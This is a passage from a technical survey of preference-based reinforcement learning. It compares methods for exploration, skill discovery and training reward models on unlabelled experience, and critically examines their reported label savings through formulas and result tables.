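Here $\mu$ is a clip's total mean score, $v$ is the sum of its squared standard deviations, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two clips have totals of 2.0 and 1.0 and each $v$ is 0.25, the probability that the first clip is preferred is 0.92. If each $v$ is 4, the probability drops to 0.64. An extra term in the loss keeps the average standard deviation near 0.05, because without it the copies can end up making identical predictions.

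The formula assumes that disagreements at different steps are independent, so it can underestimate the ensemble's uncertainty. If each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives a 50-step clip a total of about 0.7, but the total would be 5 if the same copy scored every step too high.

REC also adds an exploration bonus in the style of RUNE. At each step it draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and the ensemble's standard deviation, then adds the number's absolute value to the mean score. On average this adds 0.8 times the standard deviation, compared with RUNE's 0.05 times, and the weight doesn't decay. In the earlier example, the action scored 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 would earn about 0.60 on average, more than the action with a certain score of 0.5.

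Finally, before each retraining, REC tests every copy on the newest labels and replaces the worst one with a randomly initialised network. This can restore disagreement where the copies had agreed, but doesn't guarantee it, because the new network learns from the same labels and may pick up the same mistake.

Merk and colleagues added the changes one at a time, using 1,000 scripted labels and three runs. The table gives the best score reached during training.

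| Version | Walker | Drone loops |
|---|---|---|
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| With the new loss | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| With the bonus as well | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| With resetting as well (REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |
| PPO on the hand-written reward | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |

On the drone task, REC reached 88.4% of the score of PPO trained on the hand-written reward, and Preference PPO reached 55.2%. The bonus alone doesn't explain the gap, because the drone's score fell when the bonus was added and rose only when resetting was added too. That fits the argument that disagreement is useful only while the copies are diverse. But no version used resetting without the bonus, so resetting alone might have done as well. With three runs and such large spreads, the order of the middle rows could also be chance. Merk and colleagues did not compare REC with PEBBLE or RUNE.

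A policy was also trained on labels from one annotator, who looked at 1,064 pairs and gave 1,000 usable answers. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator had written the reward function used in the scripted tests, but agreed with it on only 60.7% of the pairs, excluding ties. The 88.4% figure therefore measures progress towards a reward that its own designer often disagreed with.

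The policies from plain Preference PPO and from PPO with the hand-written reward also flew the loops on the real drone, so the flights don't show that the bonus was the reason for REC's success.

### Planning towards what is uncertain

RUNE's agent finds an uncertain state by trial and error, then learns from the bonus to return to it. The method in *UBP2* instead plans actions that lead to such states. It simultaneously learns ensembles of reward models, dynamics models that predict the next state, and value models that estimate future reward. It starts with no stored experience, demonstrations or pre-trained models.

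At every step the planner imagines 512 sequences of actions, keeps the best 64, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this six times. It scores each imagined sequence by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right)+\gamma^H\left(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right)$$

where $\mu$ is an ensemble's average prediction and $\sigma$ its uncertainty, for the reward ($r$), the dynamics ($d$) and the value ($q$). The planner looks $H$ = 7 or 11 steps ahead, and $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. The three weights adjust automatically during training. The robot carries out only the first action, then plans again. Once the labels run out, it stops planning and follows an ordinary policy trained on the learned reward.

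The tests covered ten Meta-World tasks, with 10 to 15 runs each and a scripted teacher. Label budgets ranged from 500 for closing a door or window to 10,000 for hammering a nail, with 5,000 for opening a drawer. UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over the whole of training, against 60.8% for RUNE, 61.6% for MRN and 62.6% for a version of UBP2 with no bonuses and ordinary query selection. Because these averages include early training, they favor methods that learn early and can't be compared with the final success rates in RUNE's own tests. All the methods had the same label budget on each task, so UBP2's advantage is mainly in sample efficiency. The advantage was largest on harder tasks, such as opening a drawer, where UBP2 averaged 77.7% and RUNE 35.9%.

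Removing parts of UBP2 shows how much reward uncertainty, the part it shares with RUNE, contributes.

| Uncertainty bonuses in the plan | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward, dynamics and value | 76.1 |
| Dynamics and value | 75.5 |
| Reward and dynamics | 74.3 |
| Reward and value | 69.8 |
| Value only | 72.5 |
| Dynamics only | 70.8 |
| Reward only | 67.7 |

Removing the reward bonus lowered performance by 0.6 points overall, though on Door Open the robot did better without it (84.5% against 70.7%). Removing the dynamics bonus lowered performance by 6.3 points. This reverses Liang and colleagues' result, in which disagreement about the reward was a better guide than disagreement about the next state. One likely reason is that UBP2 plans with its dynamics model, so errors in that model directly worsen its actions, whereas PEBBLE has no such model. The value bonus may also partly duplicate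 the reward bonus, since uncertainty about future reward includes uncertainty about the reward model. Each version with a bonus removed was run only five times, so differences of a point or two mean little.

UBP2's rule for choosing questions mattered more than its reward bonus. The rule scores each pair of clips by the ensemble's mean probability that the first clip will win, plus the copies' disagreement about that probability. This favours pairs where most copies give the first clip a high probability of winning and one gives it a low probability. Without this rule, UBP2's average fell to 69.3%.

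Another test reversed the bonuses after training, so that the planner avoided uncertain states instead of seeking them. Success fell from 77.7% to 30.8% on Drawer Open and from 86.2% to 51.0% on pressing a coffee machine's button. *UBP2* suggests that its uncertainty estimates are useful for exploring but not a reliable measure of danger.

The method comes with a proof that the agent's average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues, provided that errors in its value estimates also shrink fast enough. The proof bounds the number of episodes the agent needs, but not the number of labels. It also assumes that the reward model is well calibrated, meaning that its error never exceeds a fixed multiple of its uncertainty. Where the uncertainty is zero, the error must be zero too, which rules out copies that agree but are wrong. This calibration can be guaranteed under certain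 conditions for the type of statistical model used in the proof, but the neural networks in the experiments have no such guarantee.

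## 2021–2026: Learning skills and preferences together

PEBBLE's exploration phase and RUNE's uncertainty bonus give people more varied clips to judge, but the agent still has only one policy and can't repeat an interesting movement on request. Unsupervised skill discovery removes that limit. It lets people choose among finished behaviours, and it could also save labels by making comparisons easier, since clips of two different skills should be easier to tell apart than two clips of the same half-learned skill. Other researchers have instead used preferences to decide which skills the agent learns, mostly to stop it learning skills that nobody wants.

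### Skills that an observer can recognise

At the start of each episode, a skill-discovery algorithm draws the policy's code $z$ at random, either a number (say, from 1 to 16) or a vector, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. Training maximises the mutual information between codes and states, which measures how much one reveals about the other. There are two ways to write it:

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)=H(S)-H(S\mid Z)$$

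Here $H$ is entropy, or unpredictability, and the bar means "given". The first expression, called the reverse form, is high when the codes vary and an observer can work out the code from the states. The second, called the forward form, is high when the agent visits many states overall but only a predictable few under any one code. The two are always equal, but they lead to different algorithms because each requires estimating different quantities.

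Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known method, DIAYN, which uses the reverse form. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the code from the current state. The policy's reward is

$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct code and $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing that code. With 16 equally likely codes, a discriminator that has no idea gives each one 1/16, and the reward is 0. If it gives the correct code 0.9, the reward is ln(0.9 × 16), or 2.67. On simulated robots, this reward alone produced walking and jumping. On several benchmark tasks, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

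Methods based on the forward form train a network to predict states from codes, and use the reward $\log q(s\mid z)-\log p(s)$. The second term, $-\log p(s)$, is high in states the agent has rarely visited, so it encourages exploration as PEBBLE's exploration reward does. The first term also rewards the agent for reaching states the network can predict from the code.

### Distinct skills that hardly move

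Mutual information depends on whether an observer can tell two skills apart, but not on how different they are. A four-legged robot can satisfy this objective by standing in 16 poses whose joint angles differ by a few degrees. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the objective stays the same if all the states are rescaled, so training settles on whichever solution is easiest to learn, and standing still is easier than running. They measured the distance between the first and last states of each episode. On two simulated robots, a cheetah and a four-legged "Ant", DIAYN and DADS, a forward-form method, moved less than a random policy. Longer skill training made both methods worse when a controller used the skills to jump hurdles.

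One common remedy is to give the discriminator only the robot's position on the floor, which forces the robot to learn skills that move it to different places. But this means a designer has chosen in advance what kind of skill the robot will learn, and the robot may learn only locomotion.

Park and colleagues proposed rewarding distance directly. Their method, LSD, learns a function $\phi$ that turns each state into a vector of the same size as the code. Write $\Delta=\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)$ for the change over an episode. If the discriminator's guesses follow a normal distribution centred on $\Delta$, the mutual-information objective becomes, apart from constants,

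$$-\tfrac12\lVert z-\Delta\rVert^2=\Delta^\top z-\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+\text{const}$$

The first term rewards movement in the direction of $z$, and the second penalises large movements. LSD drops the second term. It also needs a constraint, because otherwise $\phi$ could inflate $\Delta$ without the robot moving at all:

$$r=\left(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\right)^\top z,\qquad \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\le\lVert x-y\rVert$$

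Suppose $\phi$ returns the robot's position and the code is (1, 0), meaning "east". A step of 0.5 east earns a reward of 0.5, a step north earns 0, and a step of 0.5 west earns −0.5. The rewards for rocking back and forth cancel out, so the robot can get a large total reward only by ending up far to the east.

LSD treats all dimensions of the state equally, even though swinging a joint is much easier than moving a box. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) replaces ordinary distance with a learned one that stretches the dimensions that are hard to control, such as an object's position, and shrinks the easy ones. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. That number doesn't depend on how the state is represented, so METRA also works from camera images, where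 pixel differences are a poor measure of movement. It was the first method to discover varied locomotion from images for a simulated quadruped and humanoid.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's success is not evidence against mutual information as an objective, as it had seemed to be. They show that METRA learns its version of $\phi$ from an approximate lower bound on mutual information, and that its policy maximises a mutual-information term plus a bonus for exploration. Their simpler method, based on this analysis, performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. The two sides disagree about the theory, but both methods reward the agent for travelling as well as for being recognisable.

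None of these objectives contains information about what people want. A robot could score well on them by throwing itself down a staircase, because it would move far and in a recognisable way. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains skills to control specific parts of the state with few side effects on the rest, but a person still has to specify which effects matter.

### SkiP: comparing sequences of skills

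Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, used skills to bring preference learning to tasks with several stages. In their simulated kitchen, a robot arm has to complete up to three jobs in a row, such as opening a microwave and then moving a kettle. Their method, SkiP, gets its skills from recordings, not from an intrinsic reward. The recordings were 601 expert runs and 601 runs of random movement. SkiP has three steps:

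1. A teacher marks a tenth of the recordings, about 120, as good or bad. These labels train a classifier that gives every recording a probability $P$ of being good.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and then reconstructs it, learns to turn ten-step sequences of actions into codes and back. Each recording counts in proportion to $P$, so one with a probability of 0.9 has 45 times the influence of one with 0.02.
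3. A new policy learns the task by choosing one code every ten steps. The teacher compares clips made of five skills each, and the reward model scores each choice of skill instead of each action.

The third step used 300 to 1,000 labels on most tasks. On five of the six tasks, SkiP eventually matched an "oracle", a method that learned its skills only from expert recordings and then trained on the true reward. Without the labels in the first step, SkiP solved none of the tasks, because its skills also imitated the random movement.

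SkiP needed only 120 labels, partly because the question was so easy. The scripted teacher only had to label recordings as structured or random, which anyone who had collected them would know without watching them. SkiP saves people from sorting recordings, but most of the human effort is in making the 601 expert runs, which it still needs and which already show the arm using the microwave and the stove.

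The evidence for the third step is more relevant to label efficiency. Wang and colleagues compared SkiP with a version of PEBBLE that first imitated clean expert data and then learned from comparisons of ordinary clips. Despite its cleaner data, the PEBBLE version did worse than SkiP on most tasks. Some of SkiP's advantage probably has little to do with labels, since a policy that makes one decision every ten steps is easier to learn under any reward. Tripling SkiP's labels changed its performance little, so labels were no longer limiting it, but Wang and colleagues didn't test how few would have been enough.

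### Clips that people can tell apart

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) aimed to use skills to make each comparison easier. They first checked how often people misjudge similar clips by labelling 60 pairs themselves at each of several gaps in true reward. Their labels agreed with the true reward less often as the gap shrank.

Choosing queries by disagreement within the ensemble makes this problem worse. Suppose the copies of the reward model estimate the gap between two clips with an error of about 1 either way. If the true gap is 0, their predicted probabilities that the first clip is preferred range from 0.27 to 0.73, but if it is 5, they range only from 0.982 to 0.998. So the same error produces far more disagreement when the clips are equally good. Mu and colleagues prove that disagreement grows as the gap shrinks if every estimate is equally noisy. In real ensembles, estimates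 also vary more for unfamiliar clips, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

S-EPOA begins by learning skills without labels, using a forward-form method called APS. It then trains a small network $R(z)$ to predict how much learned reward a whole run of skill $z$ would earn. For two clips produced by skills $z_0$ and $z_1$, the selection score is

$$I=\left(1+|R(z_0)-R(z_1)|\right)\left(1+\operatorname{Var}(P)\right)$$

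where $\operatorname{Var}(P)$ is the ensemble's disagreement about which clip will win. Both quantities are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but a gap of only 0.1 between the skills scores 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. A pair with a disagreement of 0.6 and a gap of 0.8 scores 1.8 × 1.6 = 2.88, so S-EPOA asks about that pair instead. To start learning the task itself, the agent samples 50 skills and continues from the one with the highest predicted reward.

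The main tests used a scripted teacher that answered at random when two runs had nearly equal true returns. In the setting with the most errors, "nearly equal" meant that the returns differed by no more than 30% of the agent's recent average return. The table shows how many queries had runs this teacher could tell apart, and what share of all its answers would be correct if half the random ones were right.

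| Task | Distinguishable, disagreement (%) | Distinguishable, S-EPOA (%) | Correct, disagreement (%) | Correct, S-EPOA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 33 | 48 | 66 | 74 |
| Walker run | 24 | 46 | 62 | 73 |
| Quadruped walk | 36 | 38 | 68 | 69 |
| Quadruped run | 25 | 29 | 63 | 64 |

The improvement is substantial on the first two tasks and tiny on Quadruped. The test also suits S-EPOA unusually well, because the teacher's errors depend on the returns of whole runs, and S-EPOA chooses queries by predicting those same returns. A person sees only a 1.5-second clip and might find two good runs hard to rank for quite different reasons. In a smaller test, the researchers answered 20 queries in each of three training runs per method, and they agreed with the true reward more often on S-EPOA's queries than on those of three other methods. They knew the tasks well and had detailed instructions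 for breaking ties.

S-EPOA's comparison with SURF, a variant of PEBBLE that generates some of its own training labels, used the same error-prone teacher and, unusually, varied the number of human labels.

| Labels | S-EPOA | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 444 ± 39 | 404 ± 116 |
| 1,000 | 464 ± 37 | 438 ± 96 |
| 2,000 | 507 ± 19 | 488 ± 22 |
| 10,000 | 569 ± 197 | 468 ± 23 |

With 500 labels, S-EPOA scored about the same as SURF with 1,000, so it might halve the number of labels needed when few are available. But with 1,000 labels it didn't match SURF's score with 2,000, and most of the differences between the two methods' scores are smaller than the spread between runs. SURF is the fairest comparison because S-EPOA uses SURF's technique for generating labels.

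However many labels S-EPOA saves, it needs many more steps in the environment. It practised skills for 500,000 or a million steps before the first query, whereas the PEBBLE baseline explored for 9,000. Removing the skill phase hurt S-EPOA's performance on Quadruped, and choosing queries by skill helped further. But Mu and colleagues didn't give PEBBLE a million steps of ordinary exploration, so the benefit may come from the amount of practice rather than the skills. Two other results fit that explanation. S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods from a teacher that made no mistakes, where having clips that are easy to tell apart should matter less. And it worked about as well with DIAYN's skills as with those from APS, although DIAYN tends to produce static poses.

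Finding clips that people can tell apart may not require learning skills first. *SENIOR* selects pairs of clips by how distinct their motion is, which avoids the long skill-learning phase.

### Using preferences to choose the skills

SkiP and S-EPOA use skills to reduce the number of human labels that preference learning needs. Another group of methods uses preferences to make skill discovery safer or more useful. These methods can succeed without reducing the number of labels, and can even increase it, since ordinary skill discovery needs none.

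Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, give the example of a cooking robot that practises with a kitchen knife and discovers ways of hurting people. Their method, CDP, trains a reward model on comparisons as PEBBLE does and rescales its scores to lie between 0 and 1. All the states that score above a threshold $\beta$ form the "preferred region". CDP then divides this region among the codes, so that each skill heads for a different part of it. While exploring, the agent receives

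$$r_z(s)=\hat r(s)-\log\rho(s)+\log q(\hat s\mid z)$$

where $\hat r$ is the preference score, $\rho(s)$ is how often the agent visits a state, and $q(\hat s\mid z)$ is how well a state in the preferred region matches the current code. The three terms reward states that people like, states that are new, and states that belong to the current skill.

The threshold $\beta$ controls a trade-off between variety and relevance. When a scripted teacher preferred a simulated cheetah to run backwards, a low $\beta$ produced skills that moved it only a short distance, while a high $\beta$ produced long runs at similar speeds. The speeds varied most at $\beta=0.5$.

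In the same experiment, the labels also helped define the skills. Skills learned from the raw joint angles and speeds were irrelevant to the task. CDP instead defined skills by the features in the reward model's last hidden layer, which the model uses to predict people's choices. The cheetah then learned to run backwards at a range of speeds, much as it did when a designer had told it to vary its speed. Hussonnois and colleagues used simulated preferences throughout, and in some navigation tests they gave CDP the true reward and full knowledge of the room. They compared where the skills took the agent but didn't measure how many labels CDP needed.

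### HaSD and its label budget

CDP's preferences decide where a skill ends up, but a robot can reach a good place in a bad way. A humanoid might deliver a glass of water by balancing it on its back. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) therefore applied the preference score to every step of the skill. Their method, HaSD, adds it to LSD's reward for travelling:

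$$r=\alpha\,\hat r(s,a)+\left(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\right)^\top z$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero, which gives HaSD an equivalent of PEBBLE's exploration phase, and then rises to a constant (0.2 in the experiments). A variant called α-HaSD gives the policy $\alpha$ as an extra input and trains it with five values from 0 to 1. After training, the user can adjust $\alpha$ to get more variety or closer agreement with the preferences, without collecting new labels. This works for values between the trained ones but not outside their range.

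In a round room with four hazardous areas, LSD's skills spread everywhere, including through the hazards, while HaSD's skills avoided the hazards and still covered most of the room. The results were less clear for more complicated robots. With a simulated car, a four-legged "doggo" and an Ant, LSD failed to learn useful skills, so HaSD had to rely mainly on the preference score. In a room with a box to push, HaSD moved the box to more places than LSD with every robot, because the labels showed that the box mattered.

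Most of these experiments put no limit on feedback from the scripted teacher. The published settings list ten labelling sessions, each with 128 queries in the round room and 280 in the harder environments, for totals of 1,280 and 2,800 labels. Two further tests are relevant to how many labels HaSD needs.

In the first, Hussonnois and colleagues reduced the number of labels in the round room. With fewer labels, the skills agreed less with the preferences, and with 40 labels HaSD did about as well as LSD, which uses none. HaSD still did better on small budgets than a rival method that first learned to maximise the preference score and then varied its behaviour, because HaSD can still learn from its reward for travelling when the reward model is poor. That reward keeps the skills varied but doesn't make them safe.

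In the second test, the researchers answered 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour by looking at still images of the robot's paths. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it in place of a person while α-HaSD learned. The resulting skills were similar to those trained with the true reward, but somewhat worse. This shows that 1,400 human answers contain enough information to train skills in a simple room. A person might need to give more answers to train the agent from the start, because the paths came from earlier α-HaSD runs, which had already found varied behaviour.

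HaSD gives good evidence that preferences can make skills more acceptable. Hussonnois and colleagues didn't compare it with a method such as PEBBLE at several label budgets, so there is little evidence that its skill discovery reduces the number of labels needed.

### Category labels in place of comparisons

A single preference score also works poorly when people want several kinds of behaviour. If it favours running, HaSD may learn 20 ways of running and no way of jumping. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, replaced comparisons with categories. In their method, SRSD, a person watches one clip and names the behaviour ("running", "backflip") or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict the category of a clip,

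$$P(c\mid\sigma)=\frac{\exp\sum_t q(c\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\sum_t q(c'\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

which has the same structure as the Bradley–Terry model, except that the categories compete for one clip instead of two clips competing for a choice. Part of each skill's code names a category, and the agent earns more reward when the network recognises its behaviour as belonging to that category. SRSD adds this to a reward for distinct skills and another for exploring. The rest of the code varies the behaviour within the category, so the agent can learn several ways of running and several ways of jumping.

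Hussonnois and colleagues argue that comparisons become less informative as the number of behaviour types grows. Let $|C|$ be the number of types, counting "irrelevant" as one, and let $p$ be the chance that a random clip is irrelevant. If the other types are equally common, a clip shows any particular one with probability

$$x=\frac{1-p}{|C|-1}$$

They assume that someone first picks a type, such as running, and then draws two clips at random. The comparison counts as informative only if the first clip shows running and the second shows something else, which happens with probability $x(1-x)$. When the number of types $|C|$ is large, this probability shrinks in proportion to $1/|C|$. A category label counts as informative whenever the clip is relevant, which happens with probability $1-p$ regardless of the number of types.

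The two calculations use different standards. The comparison has to be informative about one type chosen beforehand, while the category label can be informative about any type. The table applies both standards to category labels, for the case where half of all clips are irrelevant.

| Types, including "irrelevant" | Comparison, one chosen type (%) | Category label, one chosen type (%) | Category label, any type (%) |
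|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 50 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 17 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 50 |

By the same standard, the two kinds of label become almost equally informative as the number of types grows. A system learning 16 behaviours needs examples of all 16, so even with category labels, each behaviour gets only a sixteenth of the relevant labels. The advantage of a category label is that nobody has to choose the type before seeing the clip, so no answer is wasted when the clip shows a different behaviour.

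Comparisons could avoid much of that waste too. The proof assumes that clips are drawn at random, but SRSD uses its predictions to pick equal numbers of clips from each relevant category. With random clips, only 2% of the labels for a simulated one-legged hopper and 15% for a quadruped went to relevant behaviour. SRSD's selection raised the share above half for every robot. A preference learner with one reward model per type could also search for clips that probably show a given type.

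The definition of an informative comparison is also narrow. If both clips show running, the comparison counts as uninformative, even though only such comparisons teach the agent which way of running people prefer. Category labels can't express that preference, so although they suit a user who wants one example of every behavior, a user who wants a single behavior done well still needs comparisons or some other measure of quality.

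The experiments support using category labels to cover many behaviours. Hussonnois and colleagues compared SRSD with a version of HaSD that could handle several preferences, giving each 1,400 labels. They used a round room divided into sectors and treated travelling to each desired sector as a separate behaviour. HaSD's coverage got noticeably worse from four behaviours upwards, while SRSD still covered all the sectors fairly evenly with 16. On four simulated walking and running robots, SRSD's skills were also a better starting point for further training on a task's true reward. Before that training, its advantage over HaSD was too small to be statistically reliable.

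SRSD did better than a label-free method even with only 40 labels, a budget at which HaSD showed no benefit over LSD. The two results come from different environments and measures, so they don't show how many labels SRSD saves. They suggest that a few category labels can be useful, perhaps because naming a behaviour takes less data than learning to score it.

In a test with human answers, the researchers again did the labelling themselves, giving 400 category labels in a room with four behaviours. The labels took about 18 minutes, or 2.7 seconds each, almost the same as HaSD's comparisons. They disagreed with the simulated teacher on 30% of the clips, largely because they accepted paths that ended just outside a target area, but the agent still learned similar skills. The researchers saw the paths as still images, which make a direction of travel easy to name, but deciding whether a robot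 is jogging or running may take longer.

### Using the same labels for new tasks

Preferences about skills could also save labels if people provide them once and the agent reuses the skills for many tasks. Hussonnois and colleagues tested this by training a controller to reach random points in the room with the hazards. The controller chose among existing skills and received a reward only for reaching its goal. It had no information about the hazards and no new labels. SMERL, in the table, first maximises a reward and then looks for different ways of doing so.

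| Skills used by the controller | Goals reached (%) | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD (no preferences) | 99.5 | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5 | 6.7 |
| SMERL with learned preferences | 68.9 | 3.9 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6 | 9.5 |
| DIAYN (no preferences) | 23.9 | 23.9 |

HaSD's skills cut the hazard cost by 44% and reached almost as many goals as LSD's. Each additional task of this kind reuses the original labels, so fewer labels are needed per task. The approach doesn't eliminate the hazard cost, because the controller can switch skills at every step and combine acceptable movements into a path through a hazard.

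Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied the same idea with labels from many people who want different things but share a concern for safety. One way to reuse such labels is to train a single reward model on all of them and add its score to each new task's reward. Lin and Brown proved that, with enough data and a strong enough shared concern for safety, this model ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. But the model also learns what the labellers wanted from their own tasks, which can conflict with the new task.

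The conflict is worst when one group provides most of the labels. Lin and Brown show that once that group's share of the data passes a threshold, the model ranks all behaviour exactly as the group does. The threshold depends on how far apart the disputed runs are in the group's ranking. With 100 possible runs, it's about 50% if all the disputes are between the group's best and worst runs, and 99% if some are between runs ranked next to each other. In one experiment, the majority wanted a robot to stay still and provided ten times as much data as the people who wanted it to move fast. The model learned to avoid danger but gave too much reward for staying still. Performance on new tasks fell and depended heavily on the weight given to the learned score.

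They therefore reuse skills instead of scores. Their method learns a range of skills from the crowd's preferences, and a controller then combines the skills to maximise the new task's reward alone. Nobody has to choose a weight between safety and the task, because the preferences have already shaped the skills. In simulated safety tasks, the method greatly reduced violations, performed about as well as methods trained with the true safety signal, and was much less affected when one group dominated the data. Like HaSD's controller, though, this one can only do what some combination of its skills allows, so people have to provide more labels if a new task needs a movement that none of the skills contains.

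## 2022–2026: Using unlabelled experience to train the reward model

A reward model normally learns only from the few clips that people label. Some methods save labels by also training it on the rest of the agent's experience, without changing how the agent explores. Ibarz and colleagues tried this on Atari in 2018 and gained almost nothing. Later attempts on simulated robots did better, though methods that guess the missing labels can fail badly.

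### Predicting the next state

Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REED, which guesses no labels at all. Each time new answers arrive, it trains the reward model in two stages:

1. The network turns each state and action into a vector $z_t$, and a single linear layer predicts an encoding of the next state from $z_t$. This stage uses every stored step.
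2. Another linear layer turns $z_t$ into a reward. This stage uses only the labelled pairs and the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

Two actions with similar outcomes should get similar vectors, so a label about one also changes the predicted reward for the other. One version of the first stage minimises $-\cos(\hat y_{t+1},y_{t+1})$, where $\hat y_{t+1}$ is the predicted encoding and $y_{t+1}$ the actual one. The network can make this prediction perfect but useless by giving every state the same encoding. A "contrastive" version prevents this by training the network to pick out the true next state from among others.

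In a larger 2023 study, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues reported that REED needed a tenth of PEBBLE's labels. They ran both methods at several label budgets, so the saving can be estimated directly from their results. The table gives the agent's average return during training as a share of the return earned by an agent trained on the true reward. The teacher made no mistakes, and each figure averages ten runs. The REED column covers both versions of REED.

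| Task | REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 50 | PEBBLE, 200 | PEBBLE, 500 | PEBBLE, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.62–0.66 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Cheetah | 0.63–0.70 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Quadruped | 0.65–0.83 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 on Quadruped. On Walker, 50 labels with REED were equivalent to between 200 and 500 with PEBBLE, and on Cheetah to slightly fewer than 200. REED therefore needed roughly four to ten times fewer labels on Walker and Cheetah, and more than ten times fewer on Quadruped. When the agents saw camera images instead of exact positions and speeds, REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 on all three tasks, but neither method scored above 0.07 on Cheetah.

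The gains were smaller on manipulation. On the button-pressing task, contrastive REED scored 0.49 and PEBBLE 0.37 with 2,500 labels, but PEBBLE was ahead with 20,000. The other version of REED collapsed on both manipulation tasks when it learned from exact positions. REED also encodes states and actions separately before combining them. On the button task, this network change scored higher alone (0.58 with 2,500 labels) than with the prediction stage. On Walker and Quadruped, the change alone made little difference, so the gains there came from the prediction stage.

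Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether any extra training on unlabelled images would be enough, by replacing next-state prediction with a task that only teaches the network to recognise altered copies of the same image. Averaged over five label budgets, this raised the score on Quadruped from 0.29 to 0.50, while REED reached about 0.65. The corresponding scores on Walker were 0.09, 0.20 and about 0.45. Much of REED's gain on Quadruped may therefore come from learning to interpret images rather than learning how the robot moves.

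REED can't add a false preference, but it doesn't correct one either. On Quadruped with 500 labels, it raised the score from 0.56 to 1.1 with a perfect teacher, but only from 0.48 to about 0.6 when 10% of the labels were wrong. Metcalf and colleagues describe REED's benefits as especially large when some labels are wrong, but in this case the benefit was smaller.

### Letting the reward model label its own pairs

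SURF (2022) uses the reward model to predict which clip is better in unlabelled pairs, and adds each pair to the training set with the prediction as a pseudo-label if the model is confident enough. It also creates variants of each pair by trimming the clips to slightly different lengths. When Muslimani and Taylor (2025) compare SURF with their own method in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, they set SURF's confidence threshold at 0.99 and use four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

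The threshold filters out uncertain guesses but not confident mistakes. Suppose the first few labels happened to favour clips in which a robot arm moved fast. In one unlabelled pair, the arm sweeps quickly past a drawer in the first clip and slowly pulls it open in the second. The model's scores sum to 6 for the sweep and 1 for the pull, so it gives the sweep a probability of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 0.993, and SURF records the sweep as better.

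Training on this wrong pseudo-label widens the gap between the two scores, though only slightly, because the gradient is proportional to 1 − 0.993 = 0.007. A similar pair with a gap of 4.5 has a probability of 0.989, just below the threshold. If training on the first pair raises this gap to 4.6, the probability passes 0.99 and the second pair enters the training set with the same wrong label. A correct human label on the first pair would produce a gradient about 150 times as large in the opposite direction, but a system that asks about uncertain pairs is unlikely to ask about that pair.

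Confidence is an especially poor guide when labels are few. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, point out that the Bradley–Terry loss on a labelled pair can always fall further if the gap between the scores grows. With only a few answers to fit, a network can become very sure of all of them. Their remedy is to train towards a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, which makes the best gap finite:

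$$\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the best gap is 2.94. Removing this smoothing from their method lowered its success rate from 81% to 60% on sweeping a puck into a hole, and from 65% to 50% on opening a window. They didn't try smoothing with SURF. SURF's threshold would have to change too, since a probability of 0.99 needs a gap of 4.6.

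SURF's results are correspondingly uneven. In Bai and colleagues' tests on six tasks with 100 to 4,000 labels, SURF averaged 43% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE averaged 53%. In Metcalf and colleagues' experiments, SURF scored higher than PEBBLE on Walker with 50 labels (0.47 versus 0.21) but lower on Cheetah with 500 (0.56 versus 0.86).

### Labelling bad behaviour in advance

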